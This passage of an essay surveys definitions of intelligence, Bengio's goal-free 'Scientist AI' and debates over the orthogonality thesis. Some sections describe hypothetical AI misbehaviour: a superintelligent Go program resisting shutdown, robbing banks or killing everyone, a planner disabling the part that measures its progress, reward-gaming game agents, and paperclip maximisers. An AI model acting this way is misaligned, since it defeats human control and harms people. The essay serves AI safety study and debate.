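The AI researcher Pei Wang defines intelligence as a system's capacity "to adapt to its environment while operating with insufficient knowledge and resources". Resource limits are essential to this definition, whereas Legg and Hutter left them out of theirs. Legg and Hutter's gigantic table of ready-made answers never adapts, so it presumably fails Wang's test. Chen explains that Wang cares more about effort than outcome, so a system that makes the fullest use of its limited knowledge and resources may be intelligent and still fail. When Monett and Lewis asked AI researchers and engineers about nine definitions in 2018, Wang's was the most popular, with 56% agreeing.

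Chen thinks the definition of intelligence as adaptation is too broad. Bacteria adapt, and tardigrades, which are microscopic animals, survive freezing and enormous pressure, but neither is considered intelligent. A more serious problem here is that adaptation has to be judged against a standard. For a living thing, the standard is survival and reproduction. A machine has no such standard built in, so Chen suggests checking whether it can still do its task somewhere new, as when a face-recognition system trained in Japan also works in Kenya. But the designers chose that task, so this standard still depends on a given goal. Wang also counts changing the environment to suit the agent's desires as a kind of adaptation, which assumes that the agent has desires.

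### Predicting what comes next

Defining intelligence as the ability to predict comes closest to avoiding a given goal, because a forecast can be checked against what happens. Supporters of this definition draw on the theory, associated with the philosopher Jakob Hohwy, that the brain constantly predicts what will happen and corrects itself when it is wrong. They also point out that many intelligence tests involve predicting the next item in a series.

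Chen gives the example of a student who leaves home 30 minutes before class and is only halfway there after 20 minutes. Skill at prediction explains how the student knows that walking will mean being late, but not why the student starts to run. If intelligence is defined as skill at prediction, two people who both foresee rain are equally intelligent even if only one takes an umbrella, and a weather-forecasting system is also intelligent to some degree.

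One way to add action to a definition based on prediction is to treat reducing prediction error as the aim. This leads to the dark room problem, in which a creature that wanted only to avoid surprises could find a dark, silent room and stay there. A system that predicts well is very different from one that acts to make its predictions come true, even if both are equally accurate.

The computer scientist David Gamez argues that if a machine has one goal and its output is a prediction, then its accuracy is also its success at the goal. Chen doubts that this holds for machines that have several goals or create new ones.

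### Six definitions compared

Chen chooses between definitions using a method from the philosopher Rudolf Carnap, who had faced a similar confusion over "probability". Carnap asked for a definition that stays close to ordinary use, is exact, is fruitful for science, and is as simple as the other three criteria allow. The definition can depart somewhat from ordinary use, as when zoologists stopped counting whales as fish because a different concept was more useful to them. Chen judges the definitions against these criteria in words, without scores.

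| Definition of intelligence | Main strength, according to Chen | Main weakness, according to Chen |
|---|---|---|
| Score on IQ tests | Fruitful in research on people | Excludes anyone who can't take the test; doubtful for machines |
| Solving complex problems | Simple, and close to how AI researchers measure progress | "Complex" has no exact meaning |
| Maximising reward | Simple | Subjects value outside rewards differently, and inner rewards are hard to measure |
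| Adapting to an environment | Simple | Includes bacteria and neglects planning |
| Learning efficiently | Fruitful and testable | Far from ordinary use |
| Predicting | Simple and testable | Doesn't account for action |

The reward definition favours greedy behaviour only if the tester scores each moment separately. Chen criticises it for favouring greedy agents, such as a child who eats one marshmallow now instead of waiting for two, but the child who waits gets more over the whole experiment.

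Chen prefers a seventh definition, which requires an intelligent subject both to forecast the future accurately and to be able "to benefit from that prediction". Suppose two people foresee a good olive harvest. One uses less olive oil until the price falls, and the other reserves the olive presses early and rents them out at a profit. Their forecasts are equally good, but the second person is better at benefiting from them and so counts as more intelligent.

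The word "benefit" brings a goal back into Chen's definition. Chen lets the subject decide what that goal is, and the subject may value a family or a country above personal gain. But the subject must value something, and this is partly why Chen concludes that the AI agents now in commercial use aren't intelligent. That seems a serious drawback, since the requirement would disqualify a machine that solved very hard problems entirely for the benefit of others.

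### An intelligence that wants nothing

Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, wants to build a machine of roughly that kind. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) proposed a "Scientist AI" whose training objective doesn't depend on interaction with the real world. His nonprofit, LawZero, is developing it.

*The Scientist AI*, by Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, divides agency into intelligence, goal-directedness and affordances, which are the actions open to a system. It defines intelligence as the efficient acquisition and use of abilities such as learning, memory and reasoning. A system is goal-directed if, other things being equal, it prefers one outcome to another, as a chess engine prefers winning. A program that sorts pictures into cats and dogs, trained simply to fit its data, has no preference, but it acquires one of sorts if its makers give one category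 double weight. The paper proposes building AI with as much intelligence as possible, few affordances and hardly any goal-directedness.

One obvious way goals could get into a system is through the text it learns from. People write for their own purposes, so a system that learns to imitate text may pick up those purposes too. The designers therefore want to convert most text into records of who said what. For example, "the Sun goes round the Earth" would become "Ptolemy wrote that the Sun goes round the Earth", which is true even though the original claim is false. The system can treat the record as evidence and work out whether the claim holds, without learning to imitate Ptolemy.

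A goal can also enter the system through feedback. If training rewarded forecasts for their effects, the system would learn to produce effects. The designers therefore train it on a fixed body of data and never adjust it based on what happened after someone used its answers. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) defines the target as the Bayesian posterior, the probability that a statement deserves given the starting assumptions and all the evidence in the data.

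Accurate prediction looks like a goal, and even LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* describes its predictor as having "a single overarching aim", which is to model the world accurately. Someone who wanted to be right about a flood could study the weather, or could open a dam and cause the flood. Bengio and colleagues reply that training on a fixed set of records never rewards opening the dam. The predictor has a specified objective, accuracy on the data, but if all goes well it has no learned goal, because it doesn't steer the world towards anything.

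It might still acquire one by accident. Bengio and colleagues try to limit that risk with a bound on the probability that training yields a dangerous predictor:

$$P(\text{dangerous}) \le C \times R$$

If all possible predictors are grouped by how well they fit the training objective, $R$ is the largest share of dangerous ones in any group. $C$ is the most by which training can multiply such a share. If $R$ is at most one in a billion and $C$ is at most a thousand, the risk is at most one in a million. $R$ is expected to be tiny because serious harm would take many coordinated errors, all understating the danger, and $C$ is expected to be small because nothing in the training rewards such errors. Both expectations are plausible, but the theorem doesn't prove them. It also doesn't cover honest mistakes, misuse, or agents that somebody builds around the predictor.

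Self-fulfilling forecasts are a harder test of whether a predictor has no preferences. Suppose that savers will empty a bank if the predictor's forecast is that it will likely fail, and will leave their money there if the forecast is that it is safe. Either forecast would come true, so accuracy is no basis for choosing between them. Bengio and colleagues have the predictor work out what would follow from each possible answer. A separate program then chooses, using criteria that people have written down and can inspect. The choice therefore still requires a preference, which the designers supply.

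People also supply the predictor's questions. It runs no experiments and, as Fornasiere and colleagues put it, doesn't desire new understanding. A system that runs experiments and uses tools might well outperform it. Bengio and colleagues would leave experiments and tool use to the surrounding program or to people.

No finished system exists to test any of this. Bengio and colleagues list what the conversion of text must achieve but offer no completed method, and in November 2026 Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check* still described the system as one that researchers were building. The proposal does show that the idea of an intelligence without wants is coherent. The predictor wouldn't be intelligent by Chen's definition, for the same reason that a weather-forecasting system isn't. But if it could reliably predict whether a new drug will work or a spacecraft will reach orbit, it would be odd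 not to call it intelligent.

### Intelligence before there are goals

Other theorists instead make forming goals part of intelligence. In *A Theory of Intelligences*, Hochberg (2024) still defines intelligence as the ability to achieve goals, but allows that the system may define some of those goals itself.

Weinbaum and Veitas (2015), in *Open Ended Intelligence*, reject the goal-achievement definition as incomplete. They argue that setting a goal sets a problem, and that general intelligence starts earlier, with finding or forming problems. Giving the agent a "universal goal" that contained every particular goal would not help, because whatever it did for some of them would harm others. A warehouse robot that aimed both to fill bay 3 and to keep it empty would have no reason to move. An agent can act intelligently only once something has made some outcomes matter more than others. Bengio's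 group similarly describes goals as breaking a symmetry between outcomes, but wants to prevent that break, whereas Weinbaum and Veitas think intelligence begins with it.

Weinbaum and Veitas object that the standard picture of intelligence starts with an agent and an environment that are already fully formed. Real agents develop, as does the boundary between them and their surroundings. Two agents who meet without knowing each other's goals may form new ones as they interact. Weinbaum and Veitas call the whole process by which agents, objects and goals take shape "open-ended intelligence". Their example is babies, who learn to talk even though nothing they say at first is clear.

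They are surely right that no agent arrives ready-made. But they go too far in saying that Legg and Hutter's definition excludes environments containing other intelligent agents. The definition covers every computable environment that meets its conditions, including those that contain any opponent a computer could run. Their own concept is very hard for an observer to apply, because they concede that nobody can ever speak of it clearly and offer no way to measure whether one system has more of it than another. It is also not obvious why the process that produces goals should itself count as intelligence, since evolution produced the goals of hungry animals without any understanding of hunger.

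### Choosing goals by expected surprise

In *Subjective functions* (2025), Samuel Gershman, a psychologist at Harvard, makes a similar idea precise enough to calculate. He asks how an agent might choose its own objectives and proposes a "subjective function", a rule for scoring possible goals that depends on the agent's own state. Two agents in the same place may therefore choose different goals.

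The agent works on two levels. On the upper level, it picks a goal, which is some situation it could bring about. On the lower level, it tries to reach it by ordinary reinforcement learning, with a reward of 1 in the goal situation and 0 everywhere else. The true value $V$ of a goal is the discounted reward the agent can expect if it pursues the goal with its current policy. The agent has only an estimate, $\hat V$, of this value.

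At each step it can compare what it expected with what it got. The difference is the prediction error:

$$\delta_t = r_t + \gamma \hat V_{t+1} - \hat V_t$$

Here $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$, $\hat V_t$ is the estimate at that step, and $\gamma$ is the discount factor. The error is positive when things turn out better than the agent expected. Gershman proposes that agents choose the goal with the highest expected total of these errors, with later ones discounted as usual:

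$$U = \mathbb{E}\,[\,\delta_0 + \gamma \delta_1 + \gamma^2 \delta_2 + \dots\,]$$

Written out, the first terms are

$$(r_0 + \gamma \hat V_1 - \hat V_0) + (\gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 \hat V_2 - \gamma \hat V_1) + (\gamma^2 r_2 + \gamma^3 \hat V_3 - \gamma^2 \hat V_2) + \dots$$

The $\gamma \hat V_1$ in the first bracket cancels the $-\gamma \hat V_1$ in the second, $\gamma^2 \hat V_2$ cancels in the same way, and so on down the line. All that remains is the discounted sum of the rewards, whose expected value is $V$, minus the estimate the agent started with:

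$$U = V - \hat V$$

The cancelling works only if the estimates stay fixed, or nearly so, while the agent adds up the errors.

Suppose a goal has a true value of 0.8 and the agent estimates it at 0.3. The goal's pull is the difference, 0.5. Another goal, with a true value of 0.4 and an estimate of 0.1, has a pull of 0.3, so the agent pursues the first. With practice, its estimate of the first goal rises to 0.8 and the pull falls to 0. The agent then turns to the second goal, although the first is still worth twice as much. An agent that maximised value would keep pursuing the first. Goals that are far too hard also have a pull of about 0, because their true value and the agent's estimate are both about 0. A goal that the agent overrates has a negative pull.

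Gershman argues that an agent can't easily cheat this rule. If it declared everything rewarding, nothing would be better than expected and every goal would score 0. He also offers a milder version that subtracts only part of the estimate, so that a mastered goal keeps some of its score. If the agent subtracts three quarters, the first goal still scores 0.8 − 0.75 × 0.8 = 0.2 once the agent knows its true value.

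As evidence, Gershman cites a 1974 experiment in which pigeons chose between an option that always gave food and one that gave it half the time. In the second option, a coloured light signalled in advance whether food was coming. The pigeons preferred this option even though it brought them half as much food, but only when the light was informative. On Gershman's account, they had underestimated the option's value, so a light signalling food was a pleasant surprise. He explains why people at risk of Huntington's disease often avoid genetic tests by supposing the opposite, that their estimates are too optimistic. A theory that can assume low estimates in one case and high ones in another risks fitting any result. However, Gershman gives an independent reason for the pigeons' low estimates, the delay between the light and the food, and their preference for the second option appears mainly when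 that delay is long.

Choosing by $V - \hat V$ is difficult in practice because the agent has to foresee which goals will exceed its expectations, and if it knew that exactly, it would already have corrected those expectations. It would instead need a rough sense of where it is likely to improve. Gershman acknowledges that he hasn't yet developed the framework into a practical algorithm.

### Whether two levels are really one

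A sceptic will say that such an agent doesn't choose its own objective, because somebody else decided that it should seek positive surprise. The agent picks mazes one day and puzzles the next, but always because it expects positive surprise from them. On this view, mazes and puzzles are instrumental goals, and the final goal is as fixed as a chess program's.

Gershman partly concedes this. He notes that any two-level problem of this kind can be rewritten as a single "flat" one by moving facts about the agent into the description of its situation. For example, a modeller can list the agent's hunger alongside the weather, as a condition that affects which actions are rewarded. If the modeller does the same with the agent's current goal and its estimates, one unchanging reward function covers everything the agent does.

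Gershman also defends the two levels on other grounds, first that they reduce computation. In a maze with 100 squares, any of which could be the goal, the flat version has to handle 10,000 combinations of position and goal, even before it includes the estimates. An agent that has settled on one goal has to consider only 100 positions until it chooses again. Settling on a goal may also make the agent persist with a bad choice. People do this too, and Gershman suggests that it can be useful when many goals compete for attention or rewards are rare. The two-level picture also allows for changes in what an agent finds rewarding. His example is having a baby, which can radically change what a person finds rewarding, beyond helping them get what they already wanted.

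None of this refutes the sceptic, since a convenient description may still describe a fixed objective. But the same rewriting would work on any creature whose goals change according to a rule, including human beings if theirs do, so it can't by itself show that machines lack something people have. It is also of little help to the makers in predicting what their machine will do. If the warehouse robot chose its goals by Gershman's rule, it might start stacking parcels against the fire door because it was getting better at this than it had expected. The makers would have written the rule, but to predict this behaviour they would also have needed to know what the robot had already learned.

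## Whether intelligence leaves an agent's goals open

Most definitions of intelligence leave out the agent's own goals, but intelligence might still influence them. Bostrom's orthogonality thesis is that nothing about intelligence guarantees that a sufficiently clever machine will notice that making paperclips is pointless and find something better to do, as many people expect. The name comes from geometry, where orthogonal axes meet at right angles, so a point can move along one without moving along the other.

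### What follows from the definition

Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean roughly skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends, which he calls instrumental reasoning. He argues that an agent can use such reasoning to pursue any goal, and concludes that intelligence and final goals can in principle vary independently. A superintelligence might want only to count the grains of sand on an island, or to calculate digits of pi forever.

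In the expected utility formula, the probabilities represent what an agent knows about the consequences of its actions, and the utilities separately represent what it wants. Two warehouse robots, one whose goal is deliveries and one whose goal is scans, can predict the same results from going to bay 3 or bay 5 and still choose different bays. Better predictions would help each robot choose the bay that best serves its goal.

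Bostrom allows some exceptions. A very simple system might not have enough memory for a complicated goal, and an intelligent agent with an urgent desire to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long. He also limits the thesis to intelligence, because some philosophers expect more of a rational agent. Derek Parfit imagined a man who cares about all his future pain except pain on future Tuesdays, and who would choose agony on a Tuesday over a slight ache on a Wednesday. Parfit considered this preference irrational. Bostrom takes no position on that, since the man could still be an excellent planner.

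This much follows almost directly from the definition. However, a definition can't show that something is physically possible. The definition of flying doesn't mention weight, yet no bird as heavy as a horse can fly. So the definition of intelligence doesn't show that people could build highly intelligent machines with almost any goal, still less that the machines they build will probably have bad goals. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that people who worry about AI often defend the claim that unfriendly AI is possible and then proceed as if they had shown it to be likely.

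Bostrom warns in a footnote that the thesis doesn't make it easy in practice to give a superintelligence a chosen goal. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) also uses a modest form of the thesis, which is that training a very capable system doesn't guarantee that it will have any particular final goal, such as human welfare. Showing that such a goal is unlikely, rather than just not guaranteed, would require studying how developers train their systems.

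### Hume on reason and desire

The idea that reasoning serves goals but doesn't set them is much older than computers. In his eighteenth-century text *Of the influencing motives of the will*, the philosopher David Hume argued that reason alone can never move anyone to act. He thought reasoning either works out relations between ideas, as in arithmetic, or discovers causes and effects. A merchant who adds up an account learns what sum will pay his debt, but the addition doesn't make him want to pay it. Knowing that one thing causes another makes no difference to what people do if they care about neither. Hume called reason "the slave of the passions" because he inferred that it can't resist a desire either, since only an opposing impulse could do that and reason can't produce one.

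Hume also argued that a desire can't be false, because it doesn't represent anything. People can call a desire unreasonable only if it rests on a mistaken belief or leads someone to choose means that won't work. A man who wants a fruit because he thinks it is delicious will stop wanting it once he learns that it isn't. But without such a mistake, according to Hume, it is "not contrary to reason to prefer the destruction of the whole world" to a scratched finger.

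This seems to conflict with the common experience of thinking something over and being moved by the result. Hume argues that some desires, such as kindness to children, are so calm that people mistake them for reason. When someone gives up a cruel ambition after reflecting on it, a follower of Hume can say that the person already had a calm desire and that reflection only showed what it required.

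If Hume is right, a superintelligence could discover everything there is to know about goodness and still not want to be good. Many philosophers think he is wrong, but Bostrom argues that the orthogonality thesis could still be true. Even if some beliefs can motivate by themselves, an agent might have desires strong enough to override them. An agent might also become extremely intelligent without acquiring those beliefs. Or engineers might build a system that plans very well but has nothing much like human beliefs or desires. Bostrom doesn't show that any of these will happen, but he doesn't need to, because the thesis is only about what is possible in principle.

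### Whether anyone could build such minds

Stuart Armstrong, in *General Purpose Intelligence*, tries to show that what is possible in principle is also possible for machines that people could build. He defends a narrower thesis, that highly intelligent agents can exist with more or less any final goal. He excludes goals that refer to the agent's own intelligence and goals that are too complex to use, since an agent that needed twenty years to check what its goal was, for instance, couldn't function.

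Armstrong begins with agents that could exist, whether or not anyone could make them. AIXI, Hutter's theoretical agent, maximises whatever reward it receives, so it can pursue any goal that someone can measure. No computer can run AIXI, but Armstrong imagines giving an agent like it the task of designing a machine that could run in the real world and would pursue the same goal. A critic who denies that such a machine is possible would have to believe that even this designer would fail, and that a highly motivated human society with a million years and huge resources would fail too. Armstrong finds both very hard to believe.

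Armstrong next considers machines of about human ability. Human goals already range from those of saints and firefighters to those of serial killers, and he thinks that anyone who could build a human-level AI could give it any goal that some person has had. He adds that people pursue an even wider range of instrumental goals. Many people would push buttons in any order a gunman demanded, without being any less intelligent. Armstrong suggests combining the gunman and the victim in one program, in which a simple part measures progress towards the goal and punishes the rest if there isn't enough. This would produce the right behaviour, but perhaps only while the punishment worked. The planning part acts to avoid punishment, so it might disable the measuring part if it got the chance. Armstrong expects a humanlike planner to adopt the imposed goal as its own fairly soon, which is plausible for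 people but much less certain for other minds.

Armstrong regards superhuman machines as the hardest case. He argues against the claim that all the superintelligences people build will converge on one of a few goals, however varied their makers' goals. He says that makers with some other goal would do everything they could to stop their machine from drifting towards one of these, so the claim requires them to fail even when they know about the danger. He quotes an online commenter who asked how good a chess computer would have to be before it started feeding the hungry. He admits that the argument is weaker against the more limited claim that some kinds of goal are impossible for a superintelligence.

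His best argument involves an oracle, a superintelligence that only answers questions about the world, similar to the predictor that Bengio's group wants to build. Suppose someone connects an oracle to a human-level agent whose goal is to make paperclips. The agent asks what each possible action would lead to and picks the one that yields the most paperclips. Together they form a superintelligence that pursues paperclips, so anyone who thinks this combination is impossible must also think that nobody can build an oracle. The agent must know what to ask, though it could ask the oracle for suggestions. The argument also assumes that an oracle could learn to answer so well without first acquiring goals that get in the way.

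Yudkowsky reaches a similar conclusion in Arbital's *Orthogonality Thesis*, an encyclopedia entry. If aliens offered people a fortune for every paperclip, people would have no special difficulty working out how to make a great many. They would only need to answer factual questions, such as how many paperclips a given plan would produce. A mind that simply wanted paperclips could answer the same questions without being paid. In the weak form of his thesis, at least one such mind is possible. In the strong form, it also needn't be twisted or inefficient, because pursuing a goal for its own sake is no harder than pursuing it for pay. If Anyone Builds It's *Orthogonality*, an online supplement to a book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, compares a person who makes tiny titanium cubes to feed a family with another mind that has the same calculations wired directly to its actions.

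Another argument for the thesis is that there are so many possible minds that some of them must want paperclips. Arbital concedes that this proves very little, since some possible mind presumably also believes that 2 + 2 = 5. But a mind that got its sums wrong would build bridges that fell down, while a mind that valued paperclips above people could still have perfectly accurate beliefs about both.

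One weakness of the comparison with paid work is that a person who makes cubes to feed a family has a reason that holds up on reflection, while a mind that made cubes for no further reason might not. *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure* accepts the paperclip maximiser as an illustration that intelligence doesn't guarantee human values, but rejects the assumption that such a simple goal would stay the same through open-ended reflection. It credits Jessica Taylor's *The Obliqueness Thesis* with the point that an agent doesn't divide neatly into beliefs that improve and values that stay fixed. Taylor also doesn't think that goals converge on a single point as intelligence increases, because the standard theories of ideal agents leave the utility function open.

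The AI researcher Paul Christiano, commenting on Arbital's entry, thought Yudkowsky's 99% confidence was far too high. He worried, among other things, that developers might be able to train powerful systems reliably only towards goals defined by the systems' own sensor readings. They could then build a warehouse robot that wanted high scanner counts, but not one that wanted parcels to arrive. The orthogonality thesis would be false, which would be bad news because developers might be unable to instil goals that are good for people.

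### A machine that plays Go

Müller and Cannon accept the thesis for instrumental intelligence, but object to its use in this argument:

1. People may well build a superintelligent AI, and they would be unable to control it.
2. Any level of intelligence can go with any goals.
3. Therefore, superintelligent AI could wipe out humanity.

They argue that the conclusion doesn't follow because "intelligence" means different things in the two premises. In the first it means general intelligence, the kind people have, but much more of it. In the second it means skill at reaching a given goal.

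Using one meaning throughout doesn't help, in their view. If both premises are about general intelligence, the second becomes doubtful, because people can reflect on their goals and change them, and a superintelligence should be able to do anything people can. If both are about instrumental intelligence, the first becomes doubtful. Programs already play Go far better than any human, and they threaten nobody, because they consider only the board. To become dangerous, a program would have to take account of things outside the game. People do this easily. For example, an adult playing chess with a small child may realise that the point is for both of them to enjoy it, and let the child win.

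Müller and Cannon then imagine a vastly improved Go program that can look beyond the board. According to those who worry about such machines, it could work out that it can't win if someone turns it off, or that it could rob a bank and bribe its opponent to lose. It might even conclude that killing everyone would improve its chances. Yet it supposedly couldn't conclude that keeping a promise is better than breaking it, other things being equal, or that some things matter more than winning at Go. Müller and Cannon find this limit arbitrary. They ask why a machine that can recognise what is relevant to its plans would never recognise that reflecting on its goals is relevant too.

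In *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, the mathematician Olle Häggström (2021) replied that all intelligence is instrumental. He couldn't think of any mental skill that wouldn't serve some goal. Even ethical reasoning can serve one, since a machine whose goal is to win at Go may need to know which of its actions people will find outrageous.

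He also distinguished between being able to consider a thought and being able to conclude that it is true. A superintelligence could consider whether keeping promises is better than breaking them, because people can. It could also consider whether the moon is made of green cheese, but it wouldn't come to believe it, because it is intelligent. Häggström said it may likewise consider the claim about promises without coming to believe it. If "better" means "leads to more wins at Go", then keeping a promise isn't better when everything else, including the number of wins, is equal.

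People don't use "better" that way, and a machine that understood English would know that. Häggström's other answer is more convincing. If "better" has a meaning that doesn't depend on the machine's goal, such as "produces more pleasure and less suffering", the machine could work out that killing everyone would be worse and respond, "Yes, but so what". It would understand and accept the claim, but its goal would still be to win at Go.

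This removes the arbitrary line around what the machine can think about. It can consider even its own goals, but when it asks whether to change them, it may judge the answer by the goals it already has. Whether a rational agent would always judge this way is a separate dispute. The biologist Patrik Lindenfors once asked Häggström why a brilliant paperclip maximiser couldn't realise that preserving ecosystems was a better goal. Häggström answered that a machine which switched for that reason had never really had paperclips as its final goal. By that standard, no machine could ever count as having outgrown its final goal. Häggström admits that his position is partly circular, because he was assuming that stable final goals are possible, which was part of what he was trying to defend.

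### Learning to be good

In *Ethical Learning, Natural and Artificial*, the philosopher Peter Railton (2020) suggests that moral abilities may be hard to separate from general intelligence because both develop from the same kind of learning. If so, an engineer couldn't simply remove a machine's sensitivity to right and wrong and leave the rest of its mind intact.

Much of his evidence comes from small children. To predict what the people around them will do, infants have to learn what others want and believe, and they need the same knowledge to treat others well. They also have to begin by trusting people, because an infant who waited for proof that people were reliable would never get the experience needed to find out. In their second year, children will help a stranger who is struggling with a task, without encouragement or reward. By three or four, they will resist an adult's rule if they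 think it is harmful or unfair.

Railton adds that people solve most hard problems together. A two-year-old child is about as good as a two-year-old chimpanzee at solving problems alone, but far better at working with others. Language depends on enough people using it sincerely to make listening worthwhile. He also points to research on psychopaths, who tend to have trouble with attention, self-control and foreseeing bad outcomes, even for themselves. He acknowledges that some manipulative people are intelligent and very successful. He argues that they take advantage of a community of trusting people, and that a community made up entirely of people like them would be much worse at gaining knowledge.

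In *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?*, Dung replies that moral understanding doesn't entail moral motivation. The orthogonality thesis is about intelligence and final goals, and moral reasoning is part of intelligence. A superintelligence might therefore write the best ethics papers in the world and still care only about paperclips. Dung also notes that Railton doesn't claim that every possible superintelligence would be moral. If most were moral, the thesis would still be true but much less worrying.

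The reply works well against the evidence about understanding, because knowing what another person wants is as useful for cheating them as for helping them. It works less well against the evidence about trust and cooperation, because a toddler who gets up to help a stranger is already motivated. Defenders of the thesis can find another answer in Arbital's discussion of curiosity. An agent that cares only about paperclips will still do scientific research if it can see that research leads to more paperclips. It could cooperate for the same reason. But an infant can't know in advance that trust and curiosity will be useful, and a machine that learns from scratch may be in the same position. It might need to start with something like them, at least while it is learning.

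Even then, trusting and cooperating by default falls far short of being good, since thieves also need to trust each other. Railton acknowledges that infants come to favour what is familiar and, somewhat later, people they see as members of their own group.

### If there are moral facts

A superintelligence would be motivated to act morally if there are objective moral truths, it knows them, and anyone who knows what is right is motivated to do it. Häggström calls this combination of assumptions the Moral Realism Tall Order, and doubts that all three are true.

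Moral realism is the view that some moral claims are true regardless of what anyone thinks. In a 2020 survey of professional philosophers that Dung cites, about 65% of metaethicists, who study what moral claims are, accepted it or leaned towards it. The survey didn't cover whether people can know moral truths, but Dung says that few philosophers in current debates deny that they can. If people can know moral truths, a superintelligence presumably could too.

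The link to motivation is more controversial. According to moral internalism, anyone who sincerely judges that they ought to do something is necessarily motivated to do it. In the same survey, about 41% of metaethicists favoured this view and 45% favoured its opposite, externalism. If opinions on realism and internalism were independent, about 27% would accept both (0.65 × 0.41). The true figure is probably lower, because Dung expects realists to be more likely than others to be externalists.

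Many internalists hold a weaker view, on which moral judgements motivate only people who are psychologically normal or practically rational, and a machine might be neither. A stronger motive can also override a moral one, as when someone who feels they ought to keep a promise breaks it anyway. A superintelligence might likewise be slightly reluctant to turn people into paperclips and still do it.

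Dung sets these weaknesses aside and assumes the strong version of internalism. The standard challenge to it is the amoralist, whom the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Motivation* describes as someone who seems rational and strong-willed, and seems to make moral judgements, but is completely indifferent to them. An amoralist might be a professor of ethics who gives excellent advice and feels no inclination to follow it. Strong internalists usually accept that such a professor could exist, but deny that the professor's judgements are sincere moral judgements. When the professor says that lying is wrong, the professor may mean only that other people call it wrong.

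Dung applies the same reasoning to machines. Strong internalism allows for a superintelligence that says killing is wrong and then turns everyone into paperclips without hesitating. The view implies only that the machine didn't sincerely judge killing to be wrong, and Dung observes that this "is not comforting".

Refusing to call a machine superintelligent wouldn't make it any worse at predicting, planning or building factories. This holds even if an internalist refuses because the machine makes no sincere moral judgements and so lacks an important kind of knowledge. Arbital makes a similar point about philosophers who define intelligence to include having reasonable aims. To show that the machine is less dangerous, the internalist would have to show that its indifference to morality makes it less capable.

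A superintelligence that did follow objective morality might not be safe for people either. Häggström recalls that Bostrom, in a later book, raised the possibility that the true morality requires as much pleasure as possible. Human brains probably aren't the most efficient way to produce pleasure, so a perfectly moral machine might replace people with something that feels more of it.

### Whether some abilities need particular goals

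Dung concludes that critics can undermine the orthogonality thesis only by showing that a mind needs specific final goals to have, or to learn, certain abilities. He sees some evidence that it doesn't need them. Developers can train a reinforcement learning system to be excellent at maximising almost any reward, even a pointless one. Some game-playing programs, for example, have learned to move in circles indefinitely because this earned points. Dung thinks the reward determines the system's final goal, but many researchers dispute this.

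Even in reinforcement learning, though, some rewards give an agent nothing to learn from. Suppose a robot earns a point only after making 20 two-way choices correctly in a row. If it starts by choosing at random, it will succeed about once in a million attempts ($2^{20}$ is 1,048,576), and until then it earns no points. The designers could help it learn by adding smaller rewards along the way or rewarding exploration, but either might also change the goals it ends up with.

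Dung leaves open whether a wide variety of rewards could also produce a machine able to handle the full range of complex real-world tasks. If only some rewards could, being that capable would limit the goals a machine might have. He is also unsure how far his reasoning applies to systems that learn in other ways, because it is harder to say what their final goals are.

*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) takes the firmer view that evolved intelligence is "inherently value-laden" because what an organism learns depends on what it needs to survive and flourish. This is a good reason to think that a learner must care about something, but it doesn't show what. Hawks and mice, for example, both learn a great deal about fields but want very different things from them. The argument also applies most clearly to evolved creatures, since engineers can choose what a machine learns from without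 making its survival depend on what it learns.

Häggström, following a suggestion by Armstrong, imagines a machine's goal moving through the space of possible goals as the machine develops, and asks where it could stop. It could stop almost anywhere if the orthogonality thesis is right, but only at the one true morality if the Moral Realism Tall Order holds. A third possibility is that there are a moderate number of stopping places, some good for people and some terrible. Designers would then have less freedom than the orthogonality thesis suggests, and would need to find out which starting points lead to the good ones.

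## The argument that a machine can want only what it was given

Looking for good starting points makes sense only if a machine's goals can later change. Many people doubt that they can, because they think a machine contains only what people put into it, and this doubt is older than the electronic computer.

### Surprise and learning machines

In the 1840s Ada Lovelace wrote a set of notes on the Analytical Engine, a mechanical computer that Charles Babbage designed but never finished. To guard against exaggerated ideas of its powers, she wrote that the Engine had "no pretensions" to originate anything and could do whatever people knew how to order it to do. Her notes set out how the Engine could compute the Bernoulli numbers, a sequence that appears in many mathematical formulas, and she pointed out that people had to know only the series of operations beforehand, not the result.

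Turing (1950) discussed two variants of Lovelace's remark. The first is that a machine can never do anything really new. Turing asked in return who could be certain that his own original work hadn't grown from what he had been taught. The second is that a machine can never take us by surprise. Turing said that machines surprised him very often, usually because he had done his calculations in a hurry. He thought that people who denied machines could surprise us were assuming that anyone who learns a fact sees all its consequences at once. He had also written a small program for the Manchester computer that answered one sixteen-figure number with another, and he defied anyone to learn enough from the replies to predict the answer to a number they hadn't tried.

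Turing was right that machines can surprise us, but Lovelace could have agreed. A chess program may astonish its programmer by sacrificing its queen while still playing to win, so unpredictable behaviour is not evidence that a machine has a new final goal.

Turing's writing on learning is more relevant. He suggested programming something like a child's mind, rather than an adult's, and then educating it. Part of the education would use punishments, which would make the machine less likely to repeat what it had just done, and rewards, which would make it more likely to. This is the basic idea of reinforcement learning. Turing expected the teacher to be "very largely ignorant" of what was going on inside the pupil. He described learning as a search for behaviour that would satisfy the teacher, and thought there were probably a great many ways to do so.

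He also noted that the amount of information a pupil gets from rewards and punishments can't exceed the number of rewards and punishments given. Suppose a machine has to answer yes or no in 30 kinds of situation. There are $2^{30}$, or about a billion, possible sets of answers. A teacher who marks 20 of the answers right or wrong leaves $2^{10}$, or 1,024, sets that fit the marking equally well. What the machine does in the other ten situations depends on how its makers built it and how it learns, and the teacher may never have thought about those situations.

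Turing expected some readers to find a learning machine paradoxical, since fixed rules determine everything a computer does. He answered that learning changes only lesser rules, and he compared the fixed ones to the Constitution of the United States, under which legislators can pass and repeal ordinary laws. People did write the fixed rules, as a defender of Lovelace could point out, but those rules describe how the machine changes and leave out most of what it will end up doing.

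### Why AlphaZero stays a chess player

A machine that learns new rules for getting things done doesn't necessarily acquire new desires. In *Artificial superintelligence and its limits*, Jebari and Lundborg (2020) argue that it can't acquire fundamentally new ones by itself. They were responding to a scenario from Bostrom in which a program with a narrow task gets better at searching for solutions until it spontaneously starts to behave like an agent with wide interests.

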